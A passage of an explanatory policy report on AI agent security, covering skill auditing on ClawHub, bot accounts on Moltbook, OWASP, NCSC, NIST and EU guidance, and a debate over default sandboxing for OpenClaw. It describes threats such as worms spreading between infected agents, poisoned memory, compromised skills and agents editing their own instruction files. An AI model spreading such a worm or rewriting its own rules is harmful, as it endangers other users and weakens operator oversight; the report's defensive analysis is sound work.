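ClawHub now audits skills automatically, so it has changed more than OpenClaw's defaults have. It could also require agents to get a person's consent before installing a skill with a "Review" or "Warn" status.

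Moltbook began using its puzzle for agents in February, before Meta bought the site. It has also tightened its posting caps, but the copies of its skill file are undated, so they don't show whether Meta was responsible. On 6 June, the site listed 2,895,874 registered agents, but only 206,839 (7%) had a verified human owner. If Moltbook let only verified agents post, attackers would find it harder to collect many accounts, though a worm could still spread among verified agents.

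Operators may be moving towards fewer checks. In mid-2026, the share of Claude Code users with rules that let the agent run shell commands without asking was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. There are no comparable figures over time for OpenClaw.

### What official bodies ask

Most official guidance recommends the same protections, but no one is legally required to follow it. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation, published a list of the ten main risks of agentic applications in December 2025. The list includes the misuse of tools and privileges, poisoned memory, compromised supply chains and insecure communication between agents. OWASP advises developers to give agents no more autonomy than a task needs. The UK's NCSC similarly recommends safeguards that limit an agent's actions without relying on the model.

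The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for public comments on agent security in January 2026 and announced an agent standards initiative the following month. Its standards are usually voluntary for private companies, although customers and regulators can require them.

Some authorities have tried to limit OpenClaw's use instead. The Dutch data protection authority warned against running it on systems that hold sensitive data, according to CoClaw's *The OpenClaw Security Nightmare* (2026). In March, the Chinese government restricted its use by state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, but the restrictions don't require anyone else to use a sandbox.

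Laws that don't mention agents can also apply to them. European data protection law requires organisations to secure the personal data they handle, so a business whose agent leaked its customers' emails could face a penalty. Someone like Marta, who runs an agent for private purposes, mostly falls outside that law.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to regulating defaults. From December 2027, it is due to require most software sold in the EU to have a secure default configuration. It doesn't specifically require a sandbox, and it largely exempts free software that nobody supplies commercially. The foundation behind OpenClaw may therefore have only light duties, while a company that sells a product based on OpenClaw would probably have to comply in full.

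### Should the sandbox be on by default?

*AgentWorm* recommends that OpenClaw turn the sandbox on by default and let operators opt out. Its survey supports this, because even operators who had set up authentication left the sandbox off. A default would also protect people who had no say in the decision. An infected agent can pass a worm on to strangers' agents, and an operator who is tired of approving requests has little reason to consider that harm.

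The case for leaving the choice to operators starts from what they want the software to do. Rudolph describes an agent that finds a receipt in its owner's email and sends the answer to his brother, and argues that people should be able to shape their software around their lives. A researcher quoted in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026) says that more access makes agents both more interesting and more dangerous. An operator whose agent runs on a spare computer with no private accounts may gain little from a container. If the default breaks too many tasks, operators may switch off every protection at once.

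These arguments are stronger against a strict sandbox than against a modest one. The receipt task needs access to mail and chat, but it doesn't need a shell that can open every file on the computer. OpenClaw's gateway handles chat from outside the sandbox, so many everyday tasks could continue. Installing software and using skills that need the network would be harder, and the operator would have to grant exceptions. In Codex and Cursor, the agent already asks for permission when it needs to leave the sandbox.

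OpenClaw's maintainers could also start smaller by making only AGENTS.md and SOUL.md read-only by default. However, OpenClaw 2.0 encourages new users to finish setting up their agent by talking to it, and the agent may need to edit those files to record what they want. The maintainers could allow these edits during setup, then lock the files until the operator unlocks them.
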